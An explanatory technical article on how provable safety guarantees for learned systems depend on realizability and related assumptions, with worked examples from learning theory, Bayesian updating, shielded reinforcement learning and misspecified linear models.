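# Realizability assumptions in provable safety guarantees for learned systems

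## What a provable safety guarantee says, and what realizability means

A provable safety guarantee is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a system can cause a specified harm. Engineers routinely prove such theorems about controllers for aircraft and robots. Researchers also want them for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. All such theorems rest on assumptions. Many of them rely on realizability, the assumption that the true environment, function or data source is one of the candidates the method considers.

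The theorems matter most to people who write or review safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), classical safety cases do not carry over directly to AI, partly because aircraft software is fixed after certification while AI systems keep changing through fine-tuning, retraining and new tools.

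### The conditional form

Written out, nearly every guarantee has the same shape:

**If A holds, then P(violation) ≤ δ.**

Here A is a list of assumptions, a violation is any event in which the system breaks its safety specification, and δ is the probability of a violation when everything in A is true. Some theorems have δ = 0. A statement of this form is a conditional guarantee. Its proof shows that the bound follows from A, but doesn't make A any less doubtful. If A is false, the theorem is still true, but it puts no bound on the chance of a violation.

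In a telephone network, for example, digital switches keep time with physical oscillators that run at slightly different rates, so data streams drift apart and frames drop out or repeat. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, recalls work at Bell Labs on clocks that measured how far they were out of step and adjusted their own frequency. Under the model's hypotheses, the clocks would provably converge or at least stay within a bounded error. Whether an operating network met those hypotheses depended on its signal delays, layout and hardware accuracy. If any of these changed, the guarantee might no longer have applied to the network, even though the proof was still valid.

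Software has the same gap. A proof can show that an AI agent's recorded payments all stay within a budget, but it cannot show that the service being paid charged no additional fees. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives this example and draws the general lesson that a proof connects a system to a model of that system but does not connect the model to the world. That second connection has to come from A.

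### Realizability and agnostic learning

Learning theory has the cleanest definition of realizability, and a proof short enough to show where the assumption is used. In the standard textbook treatment, *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a learner predicts whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. It has a hypothesis class H, the set of rules it can choose from. It is given m labelled papayas and picks whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on them. Realizability is the assumption that some rule in H makes no mistakes on any papaya the learner could meet (strictly, with probability one).

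A rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of all papayas. A bad rule labels one random papaya correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent papayas all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them labels the whole sample correctly is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the guarantee that if m is at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule errs on no more than a fraction ε of papayas. For example, 2,073 papayas are enough for a million candidate rules, an error limit of 1% and a δ of one in a thousand.

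Realizability enters at a step that is easy to read past. Because H contains a perfect rule, the learner always ends up with a rule that has a perfect score on the sample, so it can go wrong only if a bad rule also scores perfectly. Take the perfect rule away and the winning rule may have scored 90%. The calculation still correctly bounds the chance that a bad rule looks perfect, but that event no longer covers the ways in which the learner can fail. And the perfect rule may well not exist. Two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, and then no rule based on colour and softness gets both right. (The proof also uses independence, when it multiplies the m probabilities together. That assumption can fail separately.)

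Agnostic learning drops the realizability assumption. The examples must still be independent draws from a single distribution, but it can be any distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error is at most ε above the error of the best rule in H. For a safety reviewer, this guarantee is much weaker, because the best rule may itself have a high error. If the best rule misclassifies 20% of cases, a learner that misclassifies 21% satisfies the guarantee with ε = 1%, which would support almost nothing in a safety case.

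*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses a weaker assumption than exact realizability, requiring only that some function in the class stays within a distance κ of the truth at every input. The learner's excess error then includes an extra term of κ, and the guarantee applies only when κ is no larger than ε. This seems like progress because it allows the class to be somewhat wrong. But κ is a worst case over all inputs, so a finite test that can reveal a large κ still can't fully confirm a small one.

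Agnostic guarantees are also not always available. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, survey the known results and find them discouraging for anything beyond supervised learning, in which each example comes with its answer. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, the agnostic problem usually needs an unmanageable amount of data. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that looks for the best policy in a given class, which may not contain an optimal one. Even with a simulator and an environment that is easy to explore by a standard measure, any algorithm can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. People who prove safety theorems for agents therefore have a practical reason to assume realizability, whether or not they believe it.

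### Priors, sets of dynamics, and two relatives

Bayesian methods put the assumption into the prior, the probabilities that a learner gives to its hypotheses before it sees data. Realizability then means that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, however small. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". The reason for the condition is visible in Bayes's rule,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e),

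where h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. If P(h) is zero, the left side is zero for any evidence at all, and no quantity of data can bring the hypothesis back. (With a continuum of hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin, the condition becomes roughly that the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of the truth.) The harm bounds in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), depend on this condition explicitly.

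Methods for safe control often represent uncertainty with sets instead of probabilities. For each state and action, the model gives a set of candidate next states, and the method allows the action only if every state in the set is acceptable. The realizability assumption is that the set always contains the true next state. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls a model that satisfies this assumption well-calibrated, and its theory relies on the assumption.

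A class, or model, is misspecified when it does not contain the truth and well-specified when it does. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a definition suited to agents, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero only when the two agree. By this definition, a class is misspecified if, for some action, even its best-fitting model has a divergence from the truth greater than zero. A class can therefore be right about everything an agent has tried so far and still be misspecified because of an action the agent has never taken, in which case the agent's records contain no sign of the problem.

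Two related but distinct assumptions play the role of realizability in other methods. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each prediction and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. It assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test data would not change their joint distribution. The guarantee holds even if no candidate model is true and the underlying predictor is poor. Verified control assumes an accurate plant model, the mathematical description of the machine that the controller acts on. One could call this realizability for a class with a single member, but engineers usually aren't choosing among candidates, and they ask how large the model's error is rather than whether the class contains the true model. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) adds that safety conclusions also depend on assumptions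 about state estimation, uncertainty bounds and operating conditions, so even a perfect plant model would not be enough.

Like realizability, these related assumptions are part of A. Each connects the mathematics to the world, and the proof does not check any of them. Ordinary research practice tends to hide this because it relies on a sampling procedure that deployment lacks. As the short post *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety* points out, researchers usually take training and test sets at random from one fixed dataset, which makes the independence assumption close enough to true.

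### A worked example of misspecification

A misspecified learner sometimes does only somewhat worse, and more data corrects it. A coin-tossing example shows that this does not always happen.

Suppose a learner assumes that coin tosses are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias, and that all biases are initially equally likely. Bayesian updating then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the tosses really are independent and the bias is fixed, this probability converges to the true bias.

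The learner can also be given a sequence that no coin generated. If heads and tails strictly alternate, its prediction settles at 1/2. The class is misspecified, since no coin with independent flips alternates strictly, but 1/2 is at least the right long-run frequency, and for many purposes the error is harmless. The table gives the prediction at the end of each run for a sequence whose runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on.

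| Run just finished | Heads so far | Tosses so far | Predicted chance of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 | 3 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 6/9 ≈ 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 6/17 ≈ 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 22/33 ≈ 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 63 | 22/65 ≈ 0.338 | 64 heads |
| 64 heads | 85 | 127 | 86/129 ≈ 0.667 | 128 tails |
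| 128 tails | 85 | 255 | 86/257 ≈ 0.335 | 256 heads |

After every run of heads, the predicted probability of heads is exactly 2/3. After the k-th run, when that is a run of tails, it is (1/3)·(2^k + 2)/(2^k + 1), which falls towards 1/3. So the prediction swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur at all in the next run, and it takes roughly the first third of that run to get back to even odds. Because the runs keep doubling in length, each period in which the learner favours the wrong outcome lasts about twice as long as the one before.

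Suppose heads means a harmful outcome, and a guard allows an action whenever the predicted chance of harm is below 40%. After the run of 128 tails, the predicted chance is 33.5%, so the guard allows 28 harmful actions in a row before the prediction reaches 40%. Two runs later, after 512 tails, it allows 114. There have been 255 tosses by the end of the 128 tails. With a real coin, that would be enough to estimate the bias to within about six percentage points at 95% confidence, so under the learner's assumptions it has plenty of data.

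An agnostic guarantee still holds. After n tosses, Laplace's rule has given the observed sequence at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that the best single bias, chosen with hindsight, would have given it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the general version in *Embedded Agency*: a Bayesian learner's predictive loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior weight. Here, even the best single bias predicts the sequence badly, although the sequence is fully determined. They warn that without realizability, probabilities may be uncalibrated, estimates of averages and hidden variables may be arbitrarily bad, and the learner's beliefs can oscillate forever, much as the predictions do in the table.

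### Can realizability hold for an agent inside the world it models?

Demski and Garrabrant explain why adding hypotheses to the class, such as the doubling sequence in the coin example, cannot fully achieve realizability for an agent that is part of its environment. To model the environment in every detail, the agent would have to model itself in every detail. This self-model would need to be as big as the whole agent and still fit inside it along with a model of everything else. The agent's hypotheses therefore cannot include a full description of the true world.

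A small agent might hold the correct laws of physics and the correct initial conditions, which are compact, but be unable to work out what follows from them. The true hypothesis could then be among those it considers, but the agent could not use it in the way the theorems require. Bayesian updating needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, and the agent cannot compute those probabilities for the true one.

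Kosoy and Pathak argue that realizability fails once the environment contains agents as capable as the learner. An AI system in a market, or one that faces attackers, operates in such an environment. They give the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may have to lie outside H. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false, and Bob's assumption about Alice can fail in the same way.

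Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a variant of AIXI, an idealized agent whose prior covers all computable environments. The variant predicts its own actions along with its observations, but the process that generates those actions is harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. They proved that the variant can fail to learn an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and the agent itself might never produce such a sequence, so the result shows that failure is possible but not that it is typical. A technical change to the prior restores learning when the environment is deterministic.

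In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) constructed idealized agents whose hypotheses include the world with the agents in it. The agents rely on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that themselves consult the device, and that randomizes where a definite answer would create a paradox. These agents are incomputable, and the researchers concede that any practical approximation will likely violate this grain-of-truth property. Kosoy and Pathak, writing a year later, still list the problem of finding a general and natural class with the property as open. Neither position gives someone assessing a real system grounds to assume realizability.

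The best reply to this argument accepts it but denies that it matters much for safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems whose guarantees hold relative to a world model, a formal description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. They say the model need not be complete. It has to be detailed enough to express the safety specification, and where there is uncertainty it should over-approximate, allowing for more possibilities than can really occur. In their example, nobody can write down an accurate and readable model of human behaviour, but a world model can list a broad set of things a person might do, and a verifier can then check that the system stays safe whichever of them happens.

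In control, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* shows that an agent can stay safe with a misspecified model as long as, for every state and action in the zone where it operates, the worst next state the model predicts looks at least as dangerous as the real one. The model can be wrong about everything else. Kosoy and Pathak take a similar approach to learning. Each of their hypotheses describes only part of the environment, an adversary chooses the rest, and the learner competes with the best worst-case strategy. The approach is at an early stage, with an efficient algorithm for one linear family of problems and proofs that several small generalizations of it are computationally intractable.

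This reply seems right, but only in part. It replaces the demand for a perfect copy of the world, which an embedded agent could never meet, with the one-sided demand that the model include every way the specified harm can come about. That is much weaker than exact realizability and may be quite plausible in a closed setting, but it is still an assumption about the world and so remains part of A. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains why no further proof can discharge it in an open system. Proving that the model covers everything relevant would require a formal description of the world to compare it with, and that description would be another model. The paper allows an exception for settings where people have explicitly bounded both what they want from the system and the world in which it operates.

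Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the worry that the world is too complex for such models. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and the verifier can account for it, so a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. This helps only if the stated uncertainty is about right, which is one more assumption for A. Second, they argue that an AI system capable enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a system can predict the world without giving its overseers a model they can read and check. Third, and more convincingly, they point out that every strategy for making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that an explicit model at least lets a reviewer find those beliefs.

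## Listing the assumptions behind a theorem, with a reinforcement learning example

An explicit model helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can find every assumption about the world that the theorem depends on, and papers rarely list them all in one place. Some assumptions have numbers and headings, but others are in a lemma from an earlier paper, a constant that the code needs as input, or the definition of a symbol. To find these, a reviewer has to read the proof as well as the theorem, because the proof must use each assumption at some step, even if the paper never lists it.

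### How to read a guarantee

It helps to start with the probability δ, because a value such as 5% means little until one knows what is random and which event it covers. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent explores states whose safety level g(s) must stay at or above a threshold h, and a single δ covers all steps of the run together. In other papers, δ applies to each step separately, so the total risk grows with running time.

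The safety constraint may also apply to an average. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) guarantees zero violations in every episode, but the constraint is on the expected total in an episode. The paper mentions a drone that may draw a lot of power for a while but must not drain its battery. A drone could satisfy a constraint on the expected total and still drain its battery on some flights. The constraint in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) also averages over policies. The algorithm returns a list of policies, the user follows one drawn at random, and only the average over the list has to satisfy the constraint. The list can therefore include an unsafe policy if the others keep the average within the limit.

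The next step is to mark every symbol that refers to the world. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a small example to practise on. A car is approaching a stop sign, and a verified rule lets it accelerate only when

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

x is the car's position, v its speed, m the position of the sign, A the maximum acceleration, b the maximum braking and ε the longest time between two control decisions. All six describe the physical world. At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop. If a wet road cuts b to 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres and can end up 2.5 metres past the sign. A vision system has to work out m from camera images, and the proof does not cover that system.

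Once the symbols are marked, the assumptions sort into five kinds:

- Membership: the true function, environment or next state is in the class or set that the method considers. This is realizability and its relatives.
- Known constants: somebody has supplied a correct bound on some property of the world, such as b above. Other inputs that somebody has to get right, such as a starting set of safe states, belong here too.
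- Sampling: the data arise in a particular way, for example as independent draws, or from a simulator that the learner can restart wherever it likes.
- Implementation: the running program does what the algorithm in the theorem does.
- Specification: the formal definition of "unsafe" includes the harms that people care about.

The proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* is short enough to sort completely. The agent certifies a new state s as safe if, for some state s′ that it has already certified,

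l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h,

where l(s′) is a lower confidence limit on g(s′), and L is a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which g can change with distance. The proof is an induction. It needs a starting set that really is safe and an L that is large enough, both of which are known constants. It needs the confidence limits to hold, which the paper takes from a lemma. And its last line uses the fact that the agent only moves between certified states. That is partly an implementation assumption and partly a claim about the world, since the agent has to know where its actions lead. The specification is the choice of g and h.

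For each assumption on the list, a reviewer can then ask whether anyone can check it before use, whether the running code satisfies it, and whether a small error weakens the guarantee gradually or voids it. The answer to the last question depends on the harm as well as the mathematics. Suppose h is 0, the lower limit at s′ is 1 and L is 2, so the agent certifies states up to 0.5 away. If g can fall at a rate of 3, its value at that distance could be −0.5. The shortfall grows gradually, in proportion to the error in L, but the theorem bounds the probability of any shortfall by δ, and it gives no bound once L is too small. A small shortfall may be tolerable if g measures how far a tank is below its rated temperature and the rating has some slack, but not if g is the distance to a cliff edge.

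### Where assumptions hide

Assumptions are most often hidden in lemmas. A safety proof that uses a lemma to show that "the confidence limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ" also relies on everything the lemma assumes. For methods based on Gaussian processes, this usually includes a bound on the norm of an unknown function. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has an example within a proof. Its agent follows a learned policy but switches to a safe backup policy whenever a pessimistic estimate of the total cost reaches the budget. The inductive step relies on the true dynamics f belonging to the current set of models, F_n. This appears in the proof as a brief "since f ∈ F_n on the calibration event", but it is the realizability assumption, and the safety of every step depends on it.

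Constants are another. Kitamura and colleagues introduce their method on a one-step problem, where the agent accepts a policy only if its estimated utility, minus a margin, is at least the threshold. The margin is C times a measure of how little data the agent has, with

C = B + R√(d·ln(4K/δ)).

B bounds the size of the unknown parameters, R bounds the size of the noise, d is the number of features, and K is the number of rounds. With B = R = 1, d = 10, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, C is about 11.6. A developer who finds the agent too conservative may well set C to 1. The agent will then probably earn more reward, but the theorem will no longer apply to it. Even a developer who uses the formula still needs to obtain values for B and R.

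The abstract of the same paper states a "zero-violation guarantee" for linear problems. According to the body, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and it requires that B and R be valid bounds and that the agent start with a policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin. A footnote says that the agent can estimate the margin by running that policy, but the agent still has to know that the policy is safe. Leaving these conditions out of the abstract is not improper, and no abstract could include them all. But a safety case that quotes the abstract makes a stronger claim than anyone has proved.

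### A shielded agent that learns its own model

A shield checks an agent's proposed action against a model and replaces the action if it is unsafe in the model. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, built a shield called SPICE for agents that start with no model of their environment. In the first round of training, a random policy gathers data without a shield. SPICE then fits a model M that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and refits it after every later round.

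For each proposed action, the shield first replaces M with a linear approximation that has an error margin. It then works backwards from the requirement that the next H states all be safe to find the sequences of H actions that meet this requirement for every error within the margin. This condition on the actions is the "weakest precondition" of the title. The shield then picks the permitted sequence whose first action is closest to the proposed one and executes that first action. H was five in the experiments.

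The paper illustrates this with a car whose speed must not exceed 1. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration, plus or minus noise of at most 0.01. The car is going at 0.9, and the shield looks two steps ahead. The first acceleration can be at most 0.9, and the sum of the two accelerations can be at most 0.8. If the agent proposes 1 and the car cannot brake, the shield returns 0.8.

According to the theorem, an agent that starts in a safe state is still in a safe state after i steps, for i up to H, with probability at least (1 − δ)^i. Here δ is the chance that the model's prediction is off by more than a tolerance ε, where the only randomness is in the environment's next state. It doesn't include the chance that training produces a bad model, because the theorem assumes that training produces a good one. The theorem also depends on assumptions that aren't apparent from its statement.

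| Assumption | Kind | Can one check it before use? | Does the running code satisfy it? | Effect of a small error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every state and action, the prediction is within ε of the real next state, except with probability δ | Membership | Only near the data | Depends on each refit | A larger δ weakens the bound gradually; an ε larger than the shield's margin voids it |
| The linear approximation contains M's prediction throughout the region reachable in H steps | Implementation | Yes, by analysing M | With high probability, close to the current state | Voids the bound where it fails |
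| Some action always passes the check | World and implementation | Only with a good model | No; a backup controller steps in | Voids the bound from that step on |
| The starting state is safe | Known constant | Usually | Usually | Voids the bound |
| The next state depends only on the current state and action | Sampling | In part | Not a matter of code | The per-step probabilities no longer multiply |
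| The unsafe set includes every harm that matters | Specification | By expert review | Only if the code uses the same set | No protection against the missing harms |

The requirement that some action always passes is missing from the theorem in the main text and appears only in the appendix, as a condition called "realizable safety". The car example shows why it matters. Suppose the car accelerates by 0.8 and the noise takes its largest permitted value, so the new speed is 0.99. Looking two steps ahead again, the check now requires the next two accelerations to sum to −0.1 or less. The car can't brake, so no action passes, even though the model was exactly right. The appendix condition requires only that some sequence of actions keep the check solvable. Not accelerating at all would do that here, but the shield doesn't choose it because it always picks the action nearest to the proposed one.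 When no action passes, SPICE falls back on a simple backup controller, which Anderson and colleagues say cannot always guarantee safety.

The shield has to allow for the real next state, but the paper describes a margin that covers only the distance from the linear approximation to M's prediction. Under the accuracy assumption, the real state may be a further ε away. The proof seems to get around this by treating M's prediction as a set. Someone reviewing an implementation should therefore check that the code adds ε to the margin.

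A formula printed after the theorem is wrong. It is meant to give the maximum model error allowed for a chosen level of safety. For a horizon of five and a 5% risk, it allows the model to be wrong 98% of the time, so a team that used it would have no guarantee. The intended formula is probably 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/4), which gives about 1.3%.

In the experiments, SPICE cut violations by 89% on average compared with Constrained Policy Optimization, an established safe-learning algorithm. It still had violations in eight of the ten test environments, including 1,861 in one obstacle course and 1,211 with a pendulum. Some of these may have occurred in the first round, which ran without the shield. Anderson and colleagues also blame the linear approximation and the short horizon. But in several environments a long horizon led to more violations, because model errors accumulated over the steps until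 no action passed the check and the backup controller took over.

### How far the per-step probability stretches

The theorem covers H steps, and a deployed agent takes many more. Suppose that some action always passes the check, and that the model has an independent 0.001 chance of being wrong at each step. The probability that the model is right at all n steps is then 0.999^n, which is 99.5% for five steps, about 90% for 100, and about 37% for 1,000. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds.

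The proof therefore covers only 37% of runs from start to finish, and the theorem can't support a stronger claim in a safety case. The agent doesn't necessarily cause harm in the other 63%, and most model errors are probably harmless because the car is rarely right at the speed limit. Covering 99% of 1,000-step runs requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent test transitions without an error, and the result would hold only for the mix of states in the test.

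Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because the theorem assumes the error rate holds at every state and action, whatever happened before. In practice, people instead measure an average error rate on test data. Errors tend to cluster in unfamiliar states, and an agent that enters one is likely to stay nearby for a while. With an average rate of 0.001, and without assuming independence, the probability of 1,000 correct steps could be anywhere from 0 to 0.999.

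### Errors on the safe side

The February 2026 paper *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* replaces realizability with the one-sided condition mentioned earlier, that the model may err only on the pessimistic side. Write F(x, u) for the set of next states that its model predicts for state x and action u. The theory scores danger with a function G, which is γ^N, where γ is a number below 1 and N is the number of steps until a violation in the worst case. G is 0 if no violation ever comes, and it rises towards 1 as a violation gets closer. Safety survives misspecification if, for every state and action,

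max over x̃ in F(x, u) of min over u′ of G(x̃, u′) ≥ min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′),

where f(x, u) is the real next state. The left side scores the worst state that the model predicts and the right side scores the real one, both on the assumption that the agent then responds as well as it can. (The sentence that introduces the formula has the direction reversed, with "lower" where the formula has ≥. The formula is the correct version.)

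The result itself is sound. If the model gives an action a danger score of 0, the inequality guarantees that the real next state also has an action with a score of 0, and the same holds at every later step. The result also covers some models that are wrong. Suppose the car from the SPICE example drives into a headwind that reduces its speed by 0.05 at every step. The real next speed is then always outside the model's set, which allows errors of only 0.01, but the car is slower than predicted and stays under the limit. Whether a model is pessimistic depends on the specification, so adding a constraint can make a safe error unsafe. If the road also has a minimum speed, for example, the car may fall below it because it is slower than the model predicts.

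The inequality can't be verified from the model alone. A computer can calculate G and the left-hand side from the model, but the right-hand side contains f(x, u), which the agent is trying to learn. In the paper's deterministic environments, one visit to a state-action pair reveals f there, but that first visit must already be safe. A runtime check has the same limitation, because it can detect that the real next state was worse than predicted only after the agent has acted. Before the visit, the only grounds for believing the inequality are other assumptions about the world. Sometimes a good one comes from physics, such as a minimum friction that holds on any dry road.

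The method also relies on a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics, which lets it extend its observations to nearby states. The value it uses must not be lower than the true one. The paper tests the effect of overestimating L on a simple system whose position and velocity respond to a push, with a true constant of 1.73. With L set to 1.90, the agent could still reach all of the state-action pairs that are actually safe. With L set to 2.00, 16% above the true value, it reached only about 1% of them. A user will therefore feel strong pressure to lower L.

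The paper advises starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until a reasonable solution appears, without going below the true value. The user stops when performance is good, but nothing indicates whether L has already dropped below that value. Data offer limited help because the steepest slope in a sample can only underestimate the true maximum. The paper suggests correcting for this by fitting an extreme-value distribution to the steepest slopes from many samples, but this gives an estimate that may be too high or too low, not an upper bound. So although the one-sided condition is weaker than realizability, it is no easier to verify without independent knowledge of which way the model errs.

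### What a small misspecification costs with linear features

Many theorems in reinforcement learning describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and assume that the long-run value of an action is a weighted sum of them. In practice that is never exactly true. Even if some weighted sum is within ε of the true value everywhere, the resulting decisions can be wrong by much more than ε, unlike in supervised learning, where the resulting error is roughly ε.

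Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved the best-known negative result. They consider tasks of H steps with two actions per step and total rewards between 0 and 1. There are environments and features for which a weighted sum approximates the value of every policy to within ε, and yet any algorithm that finds a policy within 1/2 of the best, with probability 0.9, needs a number of trial runs of at least the order of

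min{|S|, 2^H, exp(dε²/16)},

where |S| is the number of states. If ε is at least of the order of √(H/d), this grows exponentially with H. The bound holds even if nothing in the environment is random and the agent knows exactly where every action leads.

The construction is a binary tree with a reward at one of its 2^(H−1) leaves. Each node gets a random feature vector of length one. Random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a weighted sum of features that uses the rewarding leaf's vector as its weights gives about 1 at that leaf and nearly 0 at the others. The class of weighted sums therefore contains a close approximation to the truth. But it contains an equally close one for every other leaf where the reward could have been, and the agent can't tell which is right until it finds the reward.

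Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, reduced the problem to a single choice among k actions and found both sides of the trade-off. A learner can query the reward of any action, and the rewards are within ε of a weighted sum of d features. For some feature sets with enough actions, finding an action within δ of the best (δ is an error here, not a probability) takes at least

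½·exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

queries on average. For any feature set, about 4d·log log d + 16 queries are enough if δ is more than 2ε(1 + √(2d)). With 1,000 features and an ε of 0.01, fewer than 8,000 queries are enough to get within 0.92 of the best action. Getting within 0.02 can take more than 10 trillion. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the affordable guarantee is close to worthless, even though the model is never wrong by more than 1%.

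The gap between 0.01 and 0.92 comes mostly from the factor √d. Supervised learning lacks this factor because the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples and errors average out. A decision-maker, however, picks the action that looks best, which is often one whose value the model overestimates. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) attributes the difference to the need to control the error at every point, not just on average.

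The possible loss is larger in tasks with many steps. With a simulator that can start from any state and action, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a loss of the order of ε√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. They believe that the (1 − γ)² cannot be improved. Long horizons increase the possible loss even without the √d. A 1994 bound by Singh and Yee, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates, limits the loss from a value estimate with error ε to 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, this limit is 198 times ε, which the survey calls pessimistic but finite. But if ε is 1% of the largest possible value, the bound permits a loss of 198% of that value, so it does not rule out any possible loss.

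These lower bounds describe a needle in a haystack, and it is fair to object that rewards in real tasks have more structure. The bounds rule out a stronger general guarantee, but they don't imply that a particular system will fail. For certain smooth function classes, *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* reduces the √d to a logarithmic factor. If only k of the features matter, a learner can get within a constant multiple of ε with about (d/ε)^k samples, according to a result by Dong and Yang cited in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024). The needle-in-a-haystack case is more plausible for harm, since safety reviewers worry about systems that are safe except in one rare combination of circumstances. By the same argument as for rewards, ruling out a single harmful action can require checking nearly every action, even with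 features that fit to within ε.

In other recent results, the loss also grows gradually with the misspecification error ε, but it can't be eliminated. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) finds that misspecification adds a term proportional to Kε to the total loss over K episodes, and notes that such a term is unavoidable in general. The loss from ordinary learning grows only with √K, so in a long deployment misspecification eventually accounts for nearly all of the total loss. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) weakens the assumption a little by requiring the function class to approximate only the targets that the algorithm computes during its run, but ε is still the worst error over all states and actions.

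### Misspecification when there is a safety constraint

A gradual loss of reward may be acceptable, but when there is a constraint, the same small error can turn a guarantee of no violations into a violation in every episode. Suppose the threshold is 1.00 and a policy has a true utility of 0.98, which the best linear fit estimates as 1.01. Early on, the agent has little data and subtracts a margin of 0.20 from the estimate, so it rejects the policy. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, and when it reaches 0.005, the agent accepts the policy. If the policy also earns the most reward, the agent will keep using it and fall short by 0.02 every time. The algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues has a similar shrinking margin, and their proof assumes that the linear model is exact. If the model is misspecified, such an agent can be safe at first and become unsafe because it has learned more, so an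 absence of violations in an early trial is weak evidence about later behaviour.

In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025), Tian and colleagues do allow for misspecification. They assume that linear features approximate the value of every policy to within ω, for both reward and constraint. Their algorithm then comes within Õ(ω) + ε of the best achievable reward, where ε is now a target that the user chooses, and the number of simulator queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. The Õ(ω) term must include a hidden factor that grows with the number of features, or the result would contradict the lower bounds above. The paper also distinguishes strict feasibility, which permits no violation, from relaxed feasibility, which permits a small one. An algorithm can remain strictly feasible despite model error by aiming above the threshold,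 provided that some policy can meet the higher threshold. Slater's constant, the amount by which the safest policy exceeds the original threshold, determines how much higher the algorithm can aim. The algorithm uses this constant to set its parameters, so the user has to know it, or a lower bound on it, in advance.

Adding a term that never shrinks, to account for the model error, fixes the shrinking margin. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) does this for the problem of finding all nearly optimal actions, and it works if the user knows a bound on the error. If the bound is too large, the linear model offers no saving over testing every action separately. The paper concludes that no such improvement is possible if the error is unknown. Lattimore and colleagues showed that LinUCB, a standard algorithm that uses the same type of confidence limits as Kitamura's,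 can fail under misspecification. Their fix also requires knowing ε.

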